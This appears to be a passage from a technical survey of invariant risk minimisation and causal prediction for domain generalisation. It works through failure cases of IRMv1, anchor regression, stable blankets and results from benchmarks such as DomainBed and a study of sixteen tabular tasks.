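In 2021, Kartik Ahuja and colleagues proposed adding an *information bottleneck*, which favours representations that retain less information about the input. In this example, X1 takes only two values in training, while X2 and X1 + X2 take four each, so the bottleneck would select X1. This helps because X1, the stable feature, is also the simpler one. But the shape of a cow varies far more than the colour of grass, so if both predicted the label perfectly in training, a bottleneck might well favour the grass.

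ERM can sometimes recover the stable features on its own. In the model with two binary features, when α = 0, the shape always gives the correct label. If the colour sometimes disagrees with the label, ERM with enough data predicts from the shape alone, because the colour adds no further information.

IRM can therefore improve on ERM only if the unstable features add information to the stable ones in training and the environments overlap enough to reveal that this information is unreliable. Kamath and colleagues report that a 2021 study of sample sizes by Ahuja, Wang and others also concluded that IRM can have an advantage only when the environments overlap significantly. The study found that neither method was clearly better when the distribution of the label given all the features is the same in every environment. IRM had an advantage when some features were effects of the label or shared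 a hidden cause with it.

The original Coloured MNIST meets both conditions. In the idealised model with α = 0.25 and training values of β = 0.1 and 0.2, ERM has a loss of 0.985 when β = 0.9, almost twice the loss of 0.5 from always predicting 0. IRM has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. The linear relaxation finds the same predictor as IRM in this case.

### Tuning and limited data

With finite samples, the true stable predictor is never exactly optimal in every environment. Kamath and colleagues simulated this using three environments with β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, changing α from 0.25 in all three to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. After this change, the only predictor that satisfied the linear relaxation was the one that always returns 0. IRMv1, by contrast, gave almost the same results with and without the perturbation for small λ, but switched abruptly to the zero predictor as λ increased.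 A suitable λ therefore depends on the amount of data, and in 2021 Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

This also affects how to read the original results on Coloured MNIST. Kamath and colleagues report that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and chose the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training *and test* environments, but did not tune ERM this way. Someone facing a new environment has no test data for making this choice. When Kamath and colleagues used random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original task, but the model with the best training objective did worse in the test than always predicting 0.

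Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the same difficulty. When they selected IRMv1 models by accuracy in the training environments, accuracy with reversed colours was 9.9%. A selection rule that also considered the invariance penalties raised this to 24.2%, still far worse than guessing.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that part of IRM's advantage may not come from invariance. On coloured digits, IRM had an accuracy of 84% and ERM 82% even when colour was equally reliable in all the training environments. Comparing the environments can't have revealed that colour was unstable, so the penalty may have helped in some other way. With very different environments, IRM had an accuracy of 95% and ERM 92%.

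### Repairing the relaxation

Chen and colleagues fix the failure that Kamath and colleagues discovered by adding a second penalty, V-REx, the variance of the losses across the training environments. In the two-feature model, the loss of the unwanted solutions depends on b_e, while the exact IRM predictor has the same loss in every environment. Chen and colleagues prove that the two penalties together leave only the exact invariant predictors in this model, for every α between 0 and 1.

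In the failure case, no choice of λ makes IRMv1 select the exact IRM predictor, because the unwanted solution also has zero penalty and a lower training error. Adding the V-REx penalty removes this obstacle but introduces another weight to tune. A fixed weighted sum of objectives also can't reach every compromise between them. PAIR therefore adjusts the weights during training, strongly favouring low penalties over low training error. The table shows its test accuracy on Coloured MNIST and on a version based on the failure case.

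| Method | Original | Failure case |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx alone | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR, best version | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 72.2% | 86.5% |
| Best possible | 75% | 90% |

In practice, the failure case can harm accuracy as well as confidence. Most of the improvement over IRMv1 seems to come from V-REx, since PAIR is better than V-REx alone by less than one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs.

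Because V-REx requires equal losses across environments, it penalises the causal rule in Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise of Y differs between environments. IRM does not. V-REx also doesn't make up for missing environments. The combination p from the first example has the same distribution given the label in both training environments, so its loss is the same in both and V-REx doesn't penalise it.

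### Needing fewer environments

The threshold in Theorem 5.1 applies to IRM's objective, which compares only the best predictions. The data may contain more information. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, write the recorded data as x = Cz_c + Dz_e. Given the label, the covariance matrices of x in two environments then differ by

(σ_1² − σ_2²)DDᵀ

where σ_1² and σ_2² are the variances of the unstable features in the two environments. If a linear combination of the recorded features has the same variance given the label in both environments, and σ_1² ≠ σ_2², then it can't contain any unstable feature. Two environments therefore reveal all the stable combinations, however many unstable features there are. Invariant-feature subspace recovery, a method that Haoxiang Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses this idea.

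The shortcut depends heavily on the model. In the example with p, the variances are all 1, so the environments have identical covariance matrices and only differences in their means can help. These differences span the unstable directions only if there are at least d_e + 1 environments, so the method would again need three. If the environments changed the variance of only some unstable features, the others would appear stable.

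Recovering the stable combinations doesn't identify the hidden variables behind them. If two stable features are independent and normal with the same variance given the label Y, rotating them gives two new features with the same properties, and we can't tell from the data which pair is the real one. Some methods, such as one by Chaochao Lu and colleagues, try to recover the hidden variables first and then look for the causes of Y among them. These methods need further assumptions about how the variables are distributed.

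Even when the stable features can be identified in principle, finding them may take too long to be practical. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single stable direction and as few as two environments. An exhaustive search finds that direction from a moderate number of samples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a certain sparse prediction problem, in which the target depends on a few unknown features among many. They assume that this sparse problem is hard and don't claim that its difficulty follows from established conjectures. Their result concerns randomly generated problems and sampled data, whereas Gu and colleagues proved hardness in the worst case with known covariances.

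However, the difficulty in these problems comes from ordinary prediction rather than from removing the unstable feature. The construction takes a hard prediction problem and adds one feature, μ_eY plus noise, whose covariance with Y visibly differs between environments. That feature is easy to discard, but the original problem of finding which of the many remaining features predict Y is still there. The theorem therefore shows that invariant prediction can be at least as hard as ordinary prediction with many irrelevant features, but it gives little evidence about whether separating stable from unstable features adds to the difficulty.

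## Is the causal predictor the best one for a new environment?

Someone who wants good predictions has to choose a rule before seeing the new environment. In the lung example, the causal rule, which predicts inflammation from exposure, has an error variance of 1 wherever the mechanism of inflammation is unchanged. Rules that also use the test reading do better in some hospitals and worse in others. One way to compare all these rules is by their worst-case risk, the largest expected error over a stated class of environments. Which rule has the lowest worst-case risk depends mostly on which environments the class includes.

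### The worst-case theorem

For any invariant set S, let f_S be the rule that predicts the average of Y given the features in S. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that no continuous rule has a smaller worst-case squared error than f_S across all environments where Y has the same distribution given these features as in training, whatever else changes.

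To prove this, let f be any competing rule and Q any environment in the class. Shuffling the features outside S among the patients in Q gives a second environment P, where those features are unrelated to Y and to the features in S. P is still in the class, because shuffling doesn't change the distribution of Y given S. The shuffled features don't help predict Y, so f has at least as much error in P as f_S does. The error of f_S is the same in P as in Q. Therefore, whatever error f_S has in one environment, f has at least that error in another.

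For example, the rule (X1 + X2)/2 has an error of 1/2 in environment A. If the hospital mixed up its test readings at random, the error would rise to 2, while the causal rule's error would stay at 1.

The theorem applies to the causal rule because, if there are no hidden confounders, PA(Y) is invariant in every environment that doesn't change Y's mechanism. But the theorem isn't about causes specifically, and it also applies to {X1, X2}, which is invariant across A and B. The rule (X1 + X2)/2 is worst-case optimal over all environments that preserve the distribution of Y given *both* features. This class excludes C, where the test is less accurate.

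Researchers can test whether a set of features is invariant in the training environments, but they can only assume that it will remain so in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues think that any non-trivial guarantee about new environments requires an assumption of this kind. Their algorithm selects the set with the smallest prediction error among those that pass a test for invariance, rather than looking for the parents. If all the training environments are identical, it tends to use every feature, whereas ICP would use none.

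Arjovsky and colleagues make a stronger claim about the class of all environments that preserve the average of Y given its parents and keep its variance within a finite range. They say that being invariant over this class, being worst-case optimal over it, and using only the direct causes of Y are equivalent properties of a predictor. They write that "one can show" this but give no proof.

The part about optimality has a short proof if Y = f(PA(Y)) + U, where the noise U has the same variance in every environment. Suppose an environment fixes all the features at the values x. A rule v then has the error

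(f(x) − v(x))² + Var(U)

The causal rule's error is Var(U) in every environment, so a rule that differs from it at even one point has a larger worst-case error. This argument assumes that environments can fix every feature at any value.

### The break-even point

Real environments rarely change so freely. Consider the rules (1 − w)X1 + wX2, where w is the weight on the test reading. Let U be the noise of inflammation and V the error of the test, so that X1 = Y − U and X2 = Y + V. The prediction error is then (1 − w)U − wV, and its variance is

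(1 − w)² + w²t²

For w = 1/2 this is (1 + t²)/4, which is less than 1 when t² is below 3. The rule that uses an effect of Y therefore predicts better than the causal rule in every hospital whose test has less than three times the error variance of the test in A, regardless of the spread of exposure.

The rule has no such protection if something replaces the test's mechanism. If a broken machine always returns the reading c, the error of (X1 + X2)/2 is 1 + s²/4 + c²/4. The error is more than 1 for any c and grows without limit as c moves away from 0.

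Suppose the researcher knows that t² will never exceed T. The rule with w = 1/(1 + T) then has the smallest worst-case error, T/(1 + T). This is less than 1 for every finite T, so the causal rule is optimal only in the limit as T goes to infinity. The table compares three rules, with s² = 1 in the last column.

| Rule | t² = 1 | t² = 4 | t² = 16 | Reading stuck at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (causal) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
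| (4X1 + X2)/5 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 5.04 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 26.25 |

The rule (4X1 + X2)/5 is the best choice for T = 4. Minimising the largest error over the training environments A, B and C gives the same rule. Arjovsky and colleagues call this approach robust learning and show that, under regularity conditions, it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training errors. It can therefore rely on unstable features, as ERM does, and its protection doesn't extend far beyond the conditions in the training data.

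It is also reasonable to judge a rule by its average error instead of its worst case. The error of (X1 + X2)/2 increases linearly with t², so its average error over many hospitals is smaller than the causal rule's if the average t² is below 3, even if a few hospitals have very poor tests.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse the average error in a model where the test's sensitivity varies instead. The reading is X2 = gY + V, where g is drawn at random for each environment. If g is zero on average, pooled regression never has a smaller average error than the causal rule. The reading is then as likely to fall as to rise with inflammation in a new environment, so giving it any weight only adds error.

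If g has a non-zero average, the causal rule is guaranteed to predict best only if g varies enough. For example, let s² = t² = 1 and let g have mean 1 and variance v. The average error of (X1 + X2)/2 is (1 + v)/2, compared with 1 for the causal rule, so the causal rule is better only if v is greater than 1, which means that the standard deviation of g exceeds its mean.

### Hidden confounders and unfamiliar inputs

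Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend the worst-case analysis to hidden confounders. They write Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ includes the effect of the confounder, so it may be correlated with X. The expected squared error of another rule v is

E[(f(X) − v(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ(f(X) − v(X))]

The first term is the error added by departing from the causal function. The last term can be negative, because a rule can use the correlation between the features and the confounder. But the last term is zero in any environment that breaks this correlation, for example by assigning exposure at random. In such an environment, no rule can have an error below Var(ξ), which is the causal function's error in every environment. So the causal function is worst-case optimal if the class contains at least one such environment.

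The causal predictor is often not the best one for a new environment. In the example where poverty H affects both exposure and inflammation (X = N + H and Y = X + H), the causal rule predicts Y = X and has an error of 1. Regression in an environment where N has variance s² = 1 gives the rule Y = 1.5X. In a new environment with a different s², that rule has an error of (1 + s²)/4, which is less than 1 whenever s² is below 3. If somebody assigned exposure at random with variance r, the regression rule's error would be 1 + r/4, and the causal rule would have the smaller error.

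For linear rules, Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function is also the only optimal choice if the environments make every combination of features vary without limit. Even when another rule has a smaller worst-case error, the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the causal function is at most 4Var(ξ) in every environment.

Effects of Y fit this framework too, because the noise of Y influences both Y and its effects, much as a confounder would. In general, a rule that is optimal for one class of interventions has a worst-case error no larger than the causal function's on any smaller class within it. If the actual interventions go beyond that class, the rule can do worse than the causal function, as (4X1 + X2)/5 does when t² is 16.

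The causal function also helps only if the researcher knows its value at the new inputs. Suppose the training data cover exposures from 0 to 10, and a new hospital has patients with an exposure of 15. Inflammation might level off above 10 or rise steeply. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if all we know is that the function is continuous, the worst-case error of any prediction rule may be arbitrarily far from the lowest achievable once interventions extend beyond the range of the training data.

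A limit on the slope helps, but only near the training range. If the slope never exceeds K and every new input lies within δ of the training range, two functions that agree on that range can differ by at most 2Kδ at a new input. If all the interventions remove the confounding, the worst-case error is therefore within 4K²δ² of the best possible value. If only some do, the bound increases by 4Kδ√Var(ξ). With K = 1 and Var(ξ) = 1, this larger bound is 0.44 for δ = 0.1 but 8 for δ = 1.

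The linear examples avoid this problem because knowing a straight line within the training range is enough to determine its values outside it. Christiansen and colleagues also propose NILE, a method that fits a flexible curve within the training range and extends it as a straight line outside that range. The accuracy of its predictions there depends on whether the true function also continues as a straight line.

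### Keeping the effects that don't change

Often a researcher expects the environments to disturb some effects of Y but not others. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define a set of features for this situation, the *stable blanket*. If the causal graph is known, one can find it in two steps:

1. Discard every direct effect of Y whose mechanism the environments change, along with all its descendants.
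2. From the remaining features, take the smallest set that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting Y.

The stable blanket consists of the parents of Y, the direct effects of Y that remain after the first step, and the other direct causes of those effects. Pfister and colleagues prove that the average of Y given the stable blanket is the same in every environment, and that no other set with this property gives a smaller error. If the environments disturb every variable except Y, the stable blanket is just PA(Y). If they disturb nothing, it is the *Markov blanket*, the smallest set that contains all the information in the features about Y.

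For example, suppose the hospitals also measure a blood marker, X3 = Y + W + N(0, 1), where W is the patient's age. Age is unrelated to exposure and inflammation, and all the laboratories measure the marker in the same way. The stable blanket is then {X1, X3, W}, and predicting Y from it gives an error variance of 1/2 in A, B and C, compared with 1 for the causal rule.

Age by itself gives no information about inflammation but is needed to interpret the marker. Without age, the marker's relation to inflammation would change in a hospital where patients' ages vary more. Adding the lung test X2 would reduce the error further, to 1/3 when t² = 1, but the stable blanket excludes it because the test's accuracy changes.

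With data from A and B alone, X2 would appear to belong to the stable blanket, so Pfister and colleagues have to assume that the training environments are informative enough. Their method, stabilised regression, fits a regression to every set of features and averages the results from the sets that are sufficiently stable and accurate.

Ordinary pooled regression comes close to the same answer if the training environments differ greatly. Suppose s² = t² = 1, but each hospital's lung test reads too high or too low by a fixed offset, which has variance v across hospitals. Pfister and colleagues calculate that pooled regression gives the test reading a weight of 1/(2 + v). The weight is 1/2 if there are no offsets and 1/10 if v = 8. A special method is therefore most useful when the new environments may differ more than the training ones did.

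### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (2018), by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, proposes a method for this kind of shift, with a tuning parameter γ that sets how large a shift to prepare for. An anchor A is an observed variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as the hospital label. Let R = Y − bᵀX be the residual of a linear rule, and let P_A(R) be the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor predicts. For hospital labels, P_A(R) is the average residual in each hospital. The method chooses b to minimise

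E[(R − P_A(R))²] + γE[(P_A(R))²]

Three values of γ give familiar methods:

- **γ = 0:** Differences between the hospitals' average residuals don't count, which amounts to adjusting for the hospital.
- **γ = 1:** The two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is pooled regression.
- **γ → ∞:** The residual must be uncorrelated with the anchor. This is the instrumental-variable estimate, and it gives the causal coefficients if the anchor is a valid instrument with at least as many independent components as there are features.

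Bühlmann explains that the objective is exactly the worst-case error over a class of shifts. These shifts act on the same variables as the anchor did in training, and their mean square is at most γ times as large.

Suppose the test reads one unit too high in half the hospitals and one unit too low in the other half, with s² = t² = 1. For the rule (1 − w)X1 + wX2 the objective is

(1 − w)² + w² + γw²

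and it is smallest at w = 1/(2 + γ). The table gives the error in new hospitals with offsets of different sizes.

| γ | Weight on the test | No offset | Offset of 1 | Offset of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 1/11 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting γ = 9 prepares for offsets up to three times as large as those in training. The resulting rule is slightly better than the causal rule in all three columns.

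A researcher can choose γ based on how large they expect the shifts to be, or by leaving out some environments and checking the predictions there. According to Bühlmann, if the data are Gaussian and γ is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (about 3.84), the method minimises the 95th percentile of the expected squared error given the anchor.

Unlike an instrumental variable, an anchor may influence Y or a hidden confounder directly. In that case the method generally can't recover the causal coefficients, but the guarantee about shifts still holds. Bühlmann calls features "diluted causal" if they keep a non-zero weight as γ → ∞, since they are relevant to Y in a stable way but aren't necessarily its causes.

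Anchor regression only uses differences between the environments' averages. In environments A, B and C all the averages are zero, so it gives the same rule as pooled regression for every γ. It is also linear, and Christiansen and colleagues show that extending its guarantee to nonlinear systems requires strong assumptions.

### When stable information makes the worst case worse

It may seem that a rule should use all the stable information it can. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, prove that this can increase the worst-case risk. Their counterexample has the following structure, which one can think of as a disease, a doctor's decision to order a scan, and the result:

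disease → scan ordered → positive result ← disease

Hospitals differ in how doctors decide whom to scan, but the scanner works the same way everywhere. A prediction rule can use the scan result without relying on the doctors' habits by treating the decision to scan as if someone had imposed it from outside.

Suppose 80% of the patients have the disease, and the scan detects 75% of cases and never gives a false positive. The rule then assigns a probability of 1 after a positive scan, 0.5 after a negative scan and 0.8 without a scan. If a hospital scans everybody, the rule's average squared error is 0.10. Always predicting 0.8 has an error of 0.16.

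Now consider a hospital where doctors recognise the disease from unrecorded symptoms and scan exactly the patients who have it. A quarter of these patients have a negative scan, and the rule gives them a probability of disease of only 0.5. The healthy patients have no scan, and the rule gives them 0.8. The rule's average error is now 0.178, whereas always predicting 0.8 still has an error of 0.16. This constant prediction is also the causal rule, because none of the features causes the disease.

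The proof by shuffling doesn't apply here, because the relation between the disease and the recorded features changes with the doctors' decisions. Liu and colleagues show that using all the stable information *is* optimal if Y has no direct effect on anything downstream of the direct effects whose mechanisms change. The example violates this condition, since the disease directly affects the result of the scan. In such cases, they train a neural network to find the mechanism for the changing features that most harms each rule, and select the rule with the smallest worst-case error.

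Still, few people would choose the constant prediction in this example. A rule that predicts 1 after a positive scan and 0.8 otherwise has the same worst-case risk, 0.16, which it reaches when nobody has a scan. Its error is smaller than the constant prediction's wherever doctors scan some of the patients with the disease.

### Predicting a cause from its effects

Diagnosis usually means inferring a disease from its symptoms, so the features may include no direct causes for a causal predictor to use. Instead, the distribution of the features given the label may stay the same across environments.

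Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of those without it. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, half of those who test positive have it. In a hospital where 50% of patients have the disease, 90% of those who test positive have it. The test works equally well in both hospitals, but because the disease is more common in one of them, neither the test nor a constant prediction meets IRM's condition. No invariant predictor exists, although the test is useful.

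The right response is to adjust the predictions to the new hospital, which may be possible without any new diagnoses. If 34% of the patients there test positive, the proportion π with the disease satisfies

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.34

This gives π = 30%, so 79% of the patients who test positive have the disease.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes a training condition that reverses IRM's. It requires the average of the features given the label, rather than the average of the label given the features, to be the same in every environment. In the lung example, the average exposure given inflammation Y is Y/2 in A and 4Y/5 in B, so exposure fails this condition. The average test reading given Y is Y in A, B and C, so the test passes. Under IRM's condition, exposure passes and the test fails.

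For yes-or-no labels, the full versions of these conditions, which compare whole distributions, are almost always incompatible if the frequency of the label varies. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given the features = likelihood ratio × π/(1 − π)

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable the features are with and without the disease. If the distribution of the features given the label is fixed, so is the likelihood ratio. The odds must then change with π, unless the features determine the label with certainty.

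Wang and Veitch's classification, described earlier, explains why no single condition suits every problem. Some methods always require the features to have the same distribution in every environment, which is the condition that suits the confounded-outcome family. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this condition would rule out the true cause in their regression example, where the spread of X1 varies. It would rule out exposure in the lung example for the same reason.

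The causal structure also determines which rule is safest. Suppose new environments can change how inflammation arises in any way, but never change the accuracy of the lung test. Then predicting that inflammation equals the test reading has an error of t² in every environment. No linear rule has a smaller worst-case error, because with any other weight on the reading, the error grows without limit as inflammation varies more.

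The causal rule has no such guarantee when the target's own mechanism changes. At hospital D, where a drug halves the effect of exposure, the causal rule's error is 1 + s²/4. With s² = t² = 1, that is 1.25, compared with 1 for the test reading. If exposure varied as much as it does in B, with s² = 4, the causal rule's error would rise to 2, while the test reading's would still be 1.

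## Do invariant or causal predictors do better on real changes of environment?

In theory, the causal rule beats a rule that uses every feature only if the new environment differs enough from the training environments. Only real data can show how often this happens. The usual test is to train on all the environments but one and measure accuracy in that one. Machine-learning researchers call an environment a domain, and they call the problem of predicting in a new one domain generalisation.

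### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. With a modern network and randomly altered copies of the training pictures, ERM did better than the specialised methods in the earlier literature, and no method in the comparison consistently beat ERM. The software for these experiments, DomainBed, became a standard benchmark.

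The comparison also had to settle how to choose a method's settings, such as the penalty weight λ in IRMv1. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered three rules:

- **Training environments:** set aside some examples from every training environment and choose the settings that predict them best.
- **Leave one out:** omit each training environment in turn and choose the settings that predict the omitted ones best.
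- **Test environment:** choose the settings that do best in the test environment. This shows what a method could achieve with ideal settings, but nobody facing a new environment can do it.

Choosing a training method's settings by accuracy in the training environments tends to favour unstable features, because the held-out examples contain the same correlations as the examples used for training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a training method also specify how to choose its settings.

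*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) includes a table of the official DomainBed results for accuracy in held-out environments on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | How reliably colour predicts the label | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation of the digits | 98.0% | 97.7% |
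| VLCS | Collection the photographs come from | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| PACS | Style (photograph, painting, cartoon, sketch) | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| OfficeHome | Style and source of the picture | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| Average | | 70.9% | 70.6% |

IRM does better on three datasets and worse on three. On Coloured MNIST, it is barely better than guessing. The much higher accuracy in the original experiment depended on choosing the settings partly by test accuracy.

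*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) reports a larger gap on five datasets, with an average accuracy of 62.0% for ERM and 60.1% for IRM. The gap comes entirely from DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in several styles, where ERM reached 33.5% and IRM 22.7%. On the other four datasets, IRM's average is slightly higher. Every method started from features that an ERM-trained network had already learned, so IRM had little opportunity to learn its own representation.

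Average accuracy also doesn't match the theory well, because the theory is about the worst case. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) proposes a method that enforces independence conditions derived from a causal graph. On real datasets, the method's average accuracy was competitive with other methods, but it had the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

Later work has criticised the benchmark without overturning its main result. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) objects to using a single test environment and to starting from networks pretrained on labelled photographs, which may already contain information about the test pictures. *Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that several of the specialised methods cope better with wrong labels in theory, but finds no clear evidence that this generally makes them more accurate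 on real data. Wang and Veitch concluded in 2022 that no invariance method consistently improved performance on real changes of environment. In June 2026, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues) still described ERM as often better than these methods on realistic benchmarks.

### Sixteen tasks with named features

Image benchmarks can't show whether *causal* features predict better, because nobody knows which features a network has learned or whether they are causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by using tabular data about people, with named features such as age and education. They studied 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The environments were regions of the United States for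 the income task, with New England held out, and groups defined by race for the diabetes task.

Nastl and Hardt classified the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. For the diabetes task, which has 25 features, the groups were:

| Group | Condition | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, sex, marital status, former smoking | 4 |
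| Arguably causal | Causal as above, or plausibly affects the target even if the target may also affect it | The above, obesity, diet, exercise | 17 |
| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | Hypertension, heart disease, stroke | 6 |

Obesity is only arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

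For each group of features, the researchers trained a wide range of models, from tree ensembles to neural networks, about 42,000 models in all. They tuned every model on data from the training environments. They then compared the best combinations of accuracy inside and outside those environments:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy both inside and outside, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
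| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal features, both inside and outside | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features essentially always predicted the more common label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy outside | 5 of 5 |

The differences between predictors varied greatly by task. In the diabetes task, all the plotted predictors had accuracies of about 87% to 88% inside and 82.5% to 83.5% outside, so using causal features lowered accuracy by at most about a percentage point. In the income task, the predictors' accuracies ranged over roughly ten points or more.

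The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than accuracy itself. A model that always predicts the more common label is right exactly as often as that label occurs, so its accuracy falls if the label becomes less common. In the seven tasks where the causal models behaved like this, the fall is weak evidence of whether the relation between the causes and the target was stable. In the hospital mortality task, the causal features had the smallest fall in accuracy for the same reason.

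Nastl and Hardt also tested invariance methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. Neither IRM nor any of four related methods did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. ICP returned a non-empty set in only one of the six tasks where they applied it. We can't tell from these results whether it returned an empty set in the other five because no set was invariant or because too many were.

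### Could the features have been misclassified?

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether misclassifying a few features had made the causal features look worse than they are. They removed each causal feature in turn, added one feature at a time to the arguably causal ones, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in every task. Outside the training environments, hardly any of the smaller sets did better than the full set.

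All the exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly in an online learning program. Every random subset that beat the full set left out the skill being tested, such as rounding, and so did the successful subset from the removal test. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this pattern, which is odd because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

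Random subsets of features are a more thorough test in some tasks than in others. The task about lead in children's blood has seven features and therefore only 128 subsets, so 500 random draws would cover nearly all of them. The two intensive-care tasks have 7,491 features each, so 500 subsets are a negligible share of those possible. Even testing every subset would not make up for a cause that nobody recorded.

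Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory. The worst-case theorem requires the features to include all the direct causes, and it allows arbitrarily large changes to the features. They doubt that typical tabular data meet these assumptions, and think supporters of causal methods should now provide real datasets on which the methods succeed.

To explain why using all the features works so well, they suggest that the best classifier in one environment is also the best in the others if the environments are reweightings of one another. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if the weights depend on the label, as when a disease is more common in one hospital. With the earlier diagnostic test, for example, a patient who tests positive is probably healthy if 5% of the patients have the disease but probably ill if 50% do.

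### Do the benchmarks contain the right changes?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks cannot reveal whether a model relies on unstable features. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate inside the training environments also tend to be more accurate outside them, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to expose a model's reliance on unstable features, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold.

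Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a news article about this work, gives the example of a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on similar X-rays but may miss the patients who still need a diagnosis. It would also score well on a benchmark in which every hospital's X-rays contain such tubes.

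A simple model shows how the argument works. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, a direct reply to Nastl and Hardt, generated data from

Y = ax + s(bᵀr) + N(0, 1)

where x is a causal feature, r contains the features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. When s was also 1 in the test, the rule with all the features did better. When s was −1, the causal rule did better.

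To extend this to other values of s, suppose that x and r are independent with mean zero and that bᵀr has variance 1. A rule that gives bᵀr weight c has error 1 + (1 − c)² in training and 1 + (s − c)² in the test. The causal rule has c = 0, and the rule that uses all the features has c = 1.

| Test environment | Causal rule | All features | As c rises from 0 to 1, test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 2 | 1 | falls |
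| s = 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | falls, then rises |
| s = 0 | 1 | 2 | rises |
| s = −1 | 2 | 5 | rises |

Training error always falls as c rises. When s = 1, test error falls too, as in accuracy on the line. When s is 0 or less, the model with the lower training error has the higher test error. The causal rule does better whenever s is below 1/2, even without a complete reversal. But the equation has r on its right-hand side. If it is read as a structural equation, r is a direct cause of Y, and a change in s is a change in the target's mechanism. The experiment therefore shows that *unstable* features are dangerous, but it doesn't show this for non-causal features in general.

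Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, another collection of benchmarks, and found that most show accuracy on the line. In a second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern may arise from pooling very different test examples. They searched for groups of test examples on which models with higher training accuracy do worse. Such a search will probably find some groups by chance, but the paper reports that these groups sometimes make up more than half of the standard test set.

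Researchers disagree about what a benchmark should contain. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes datasets whose environments contain different kinds of pictures, such as photographs and sketches, from datasets like Coloured MNIST, in which a feature's correlation with the label changes. Most earlier work had used the first kind. *NICO++* (2023) counts it as a strength of its dataset that the pictures vary greatly between environments while the relation between picture and label changes little. A method designed for changing correlations has little to gain on such a dataset.

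### Does this answer Nastl and Hardt?

This partly accounts for those results. Anti-causal features improved accuracy outside the training environments in all five tasks that have them, so the changes of environment were evidently too small to make those features harmful. But in two of the five tasks, models trained only on anti-causal features did extremely badly outside the training environments. Some of these features may therefore have been quite unstable but still useful in combination with others. Salaudeen and colleagues mainly examined images, so their work doesn't directly establish that the 16 tabular tasks are unsuitable.

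Machlanski and colleagues looked at three of those tasks, predicting income, public health insurance and voting, where the causal features had done especially badly. Using Nastl and Hardt's own measurements, they found that the relation to the target often changed most for the features classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. For many of the other features it changed little or not at all, so it is unsurprising that using all the features worked better.

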